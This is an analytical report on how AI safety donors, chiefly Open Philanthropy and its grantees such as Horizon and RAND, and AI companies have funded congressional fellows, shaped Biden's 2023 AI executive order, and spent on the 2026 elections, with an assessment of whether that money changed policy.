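David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or AI companies. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Venkatasubramanian called the arrangement "kind of hidden" and compared it to the Washington network of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, went further, saying Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.

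"Covertly" is too strong, because Horizon's website listed its fellows and where they worked. Politico used that list to identify many of them, and Open Philanthropy's grant page names all 15 fellows in the first group and their hosts. Skaggs's complaint still has some force, because a lawmaker who met a Horizon fellow would have had to research Horizon's donors to find the link, which Senate forms do not cover.

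Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, objected to the placements themselves, arguing that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests or draft laws that might benefit its backers. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," Stretton said. Open Philanthropy does not sell AI, so this description depends on its ties to companies that do.

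Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and Matheny all had ties to OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Levine said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz was also among the investors who put $124 million into Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who handled both of the main CSET grants, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, though Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023 Matheny became a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and RAND called him "financially disinterested".

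Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from the Anthropic investment would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". The article did not give the size of his stake or a deadline for the transfer. FTX's estate profited from Anthropic shares from a later round, so his shares are probably worth far more than he paid.

The pledge is a good answer to the suspicion that he is using philanthropy to get richer. But he still has a conflict of interest, because a policy that made Anthropic more valuable would give his philanthropy more money to spend, including in Washington.

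The companies disagreed about whether they wanted licensing, which weakens the suggestion that they were using the network to obtain it. Altman supported licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Venkatasubramanian, like Raji, expected licensing to favour the leading companies. Even if they were right, that would not show that the fellows' funder wanted licensing to have this effect.

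### Fellows paid for by technology companies

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 3 December 2023) reported on six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate in October 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. The fellows worked for the Senate Banking Committee and for five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

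The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next regular class would start too late to help Congress with AI, then asked friends who ran technology companies to contribute. AAAS added the six places within weeks. It said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, much the same defence that Horizon offered.

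Stretton made the same objection to these fellows, saying that most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The companies' conflict of interest is clearer than Open Philanthropy's, since any AI law would affect their own products. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed to the companies' long record of using money to shape policy in their favour.

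Funders of AI ethics have also paid for congressional technologists. TechCongress has placed nearly 100 fellows since 2016. It started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, considers it a "red flag" if an applicant wants to work only on AI, while Horizon recruits mainly for AI and biotechnology. Horizon's focus makes its fellows more useful to an office writing an AI bill, and also more likely to work on subjects its largest donor cares about.

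Some critics of these programmes think Congress would be worse off without them. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology group, considered corporate sponsorship almost certainly unethical but called fellowships a valuable stopgap for committees short of expertise. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellows.

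### Horizon after 2023

Horizon kept growing after the investigation. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A more recent Horizon advertisement offers salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and lists the White House and the Department of War among past placements. Founders Pledge's donor profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, says that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. If so, a year or two of private funding often leads to a lasting career in Washington.

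The Examiner's report contains firmer evidence of work on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. But many national security conservatives want the same controls, so these fellows may simply have been doing what their offices wanted.

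Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the act. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct its fellows' work. A person close to the institute said that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of EA.

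The bill would have given American AI developers priority in buying chips, but it would also have restricted foreign sales by Nvidia, which had helped pay for the AAAS fellows.

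## Whether the money changed policy

Money from AI safety donors probably helped shape one major policy, the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress never adopted the licensing regime that critics feared, and the states have passed many more laws on present harms than on catastrophic risk. By 2026 AI companies and their investors were among the largest political donors in the dispute, and one of those companies, Anthropic, was helping fund the safety side.

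### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In December 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in writing the order. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the licensing proposal that April, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. They worked particularly on section 4, which covers safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, cited these findings in a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The Washington Examiner reported that, days before the signing, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action".

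RAND described its role more modestly. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that a RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that its job was to do research and share it with policymakers. Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND centre on biological and technological threats, told VentureBeat that Politico's article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo added that the order's rules on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from promises companies had made to the White House months before RAND published its report on protecting them.

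In defending itself, RAND conceded the most important point, that some provisions began as its suggestions. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that this made RAND an "influence operation" because it was not simply helping officials write up their own priorities.

Cruz also wrote that the order contains all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate panel that September. His letter is partisan, and it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the official testified only six weeks before the signing, when RAND was already advising the White House, and may have been recommending what the administration planned to do anyway.

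Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million in the month of the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. That grant probably came too late to pay for the drafting, but the grants from earlier in 2023 came early enough to do so.

### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is much more forceful on large models than on civil rights or labour. Section 4 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report to the government on the training, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a central worry in AI safety.

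Workers and civil rights each got a section of their own, but these mostly asked agencies for reports, meetings and guidance:

- The Labor Department had 180 days to publish best practices for employers. Other agencies then had to consider encouraging their use.
- The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction.
- The housing department had to issue guidance on how tenant screening could break existing law. The order only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to do the same.

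This difference fits the critics' account, but the limits of presidential power explain much of it. A president cannot create new rights for tenants or workers without Congress. Discrimination in housing was already illegal, so the order told agencies to explain how the law applied to AI. No comparable law covered advanced models, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, which concerns national defence, to demand the reports. The reporting rule was also weaker than it sounds, because companies had to disclose their test results but could still release a model after a bad result.

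Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office, so the reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. The repeal also ended the order's civil rights and labour provisions. Fortune (2025) reported that his new policy also threatened Biden's efforts to curb the government's use of discriminatory AI tools, such as facial recognition linked to wrongful arrests of Black men.

### The fate of licensing

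The order did not include licensing, which both Alstott and Matheny had promoted earlier in 2023, and the idea soon lost support in Congress. In May 2024, Politico reported that a new group of lobbyists had become the dominant one in Washington. IBM and Meta led the campaign, and its other backers included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

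Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out". By the time of Politico's report, he was co-chair of the House AI task force and wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Obernolte might have opposed licensing anyway, so the article does not prove that the companies changed his mind. If they did, safety donors lost the argument to richer opponents within months of the executive order.

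In May 2026, David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied Trump not to sign a planned order on advanced AI, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline. It also explicitly prohibits licensing requirements (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

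Something close to licensing still emerged ten days later, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the suspension as an alternative to the order's voluntary approach, and in October a Lawfare analysis called the overall result a "de facto" licensing system. An administration hostile to safety donors had imposed it on the company with the closest ties to them, whereas critics had feared that those donors would obtain licensing and that leading companies would benefit.

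### What Congress and the states enacted

Congress has done little about either kind of harm. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would make large developers undergo safety audits twice a year and, for three years, stop states from passing new AI rules. It would be the first federal regulatory framework for AI, according to Shaw (2026) in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. The clearest federal law so far, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

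The states have been far more active. Shaw reports that 38 states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination, privacy, deepfakes and automated hiring. Laws on catastrophic risk are much rarer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires a company to get permission to build a model.

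California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stronger bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. He said that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. He also signed several bills on deepfakes that year. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite these decisions, along with Biden's order, as evidence that talk of existential risk has not distracted politicians from present harms. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.)

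The evidence rules out the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which lawmakers stop dealing with present harms altogether, but it can't show how much more they would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction. A count of laws also hides differences in strength, since a narrow ban on election deepfakes counts the same as a broad law on discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues themselves accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent a catastrophe, so people who disagree about the main danger would spend a limited budget differently.

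### Public concern and legislative time

Experiments have tested the distraction claim directly, but on the public rather than on lawmakers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

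Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

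The second study found one sign of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the third study, which had more participants and had each of them rate every type of outcome, there was instead a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The earlier drop therefore looks like a fluke, although years of news coverage might have a different effect from a single set of headlines.

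These results reveal little about Congress. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but Congress has limited hearings, staff time and votes. If a committee devotes its only AI hearing of the spring to bioweapons, facial recognition gets no hearing that spring, even if every member cares about both. This was Venkatasubramanian's worry about Congress. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise finds that the experiments don't settle the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

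Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public, whereas messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. If safety groups adopt such messages, they will compete less with ethics groups for lawmakers' attention and might support some of the same bills.

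### Company money and the 2026 elections

AI companies now spend far more on politics than funders spend on the fellowships. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total covers about two years and is 18 times Horizon's average annual income. Coefficient Giving spent more, $351 million on AI safety in 2025, but much of it went to research and training, and US tax law bars charitable foundations from backing candidates.

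Companies also lobby between elections. In May 2026 a technology trade group's nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw found that Lieu's legislative director was among them. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft bill, which included a three-year bar on new state rules. The trade group praised the draft. The timing shows how much access the companies had, but it doesn't show that the trip changed the text, because a bill that long must have been largely written beforehand.

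The best-known industry group is Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Donors including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given it $50 million by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026).

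*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), published by Transformer, reported that the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and had just over $20 million left. Together, those sums roughly match the $50 million, so the "more than $100 million" the group advertised at its launch probably included pledges that donors never paid. Brockman, for example, withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

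The spending achieved little. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

By then, groups that favour regulation had caught up in spending. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a count showing that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, and said that companies had got very little in return across 35 elections. After the November vote, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few races. Transformer has a stake in the story because of its main funder. A group's win rate also depends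 heavily on which races it enters, and the Democrats won both houses by wide margins.

These elections are hard to describe as a contest between industry and safety because Anthropic, an AI company, funds Public First, one of the largest pro-safety groups. The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as an industry donor, while Fortune's figures put Public First on the safety side. Since either motive would produce the same donation, critics can say that Anthropic is buying the rules it prefers, and safety advocates can reply that it is paying for regulation that will bind it.

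Employees' donations are just as hard to classify. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although the company's president wanted him to lose.

### Why a matching bill does not prove influence

Much of the evidence on both sides shows only that a donor wanted a policy, someone linked to the donor worked in government, and the government adopted the policy. That is not enough to show that the money changed policy, as an example from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) illustrates. While Matheny worked in the Biden White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. Buchanan then helped design the limits on sales of advanced chips to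 China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so Buchanan may have favoured chip controls regardless of who funded CSET. The origins of Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act are just as unclear. While hosting its Horizon fellow, his office was also working with Elizabeth Warren's office on complaints about Nvidia's dealings with China.

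Policies can also return without the people who first promoted them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 2026 Trump's advisers were close to adopting many of the Biden policies they had once opposed. Alondra Nelson, who worked on AI in the Biden White House, told KNKX (2026) that the "exact same sort of preview" of new models had existed under Biden. Trump's team had strong political reasons to reject an idea associated with Open Philanthropy's grantees. Its change of course suggests that advances in AI models can move a government towards testing without much help from donors, though officials may have found the policy easier to adopt because others had already developed it.

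A better test would be to trace a single provision through its drafts. For section 4 of Biden's order, this would mean comparing RAND's text with whatever White House staff had already written, then asking the officials who chose the final wording why they chose it. Cruz requested some of this information in September 2024, when he told RAND to explain its role in detail and name everyone there who had worked on the order.
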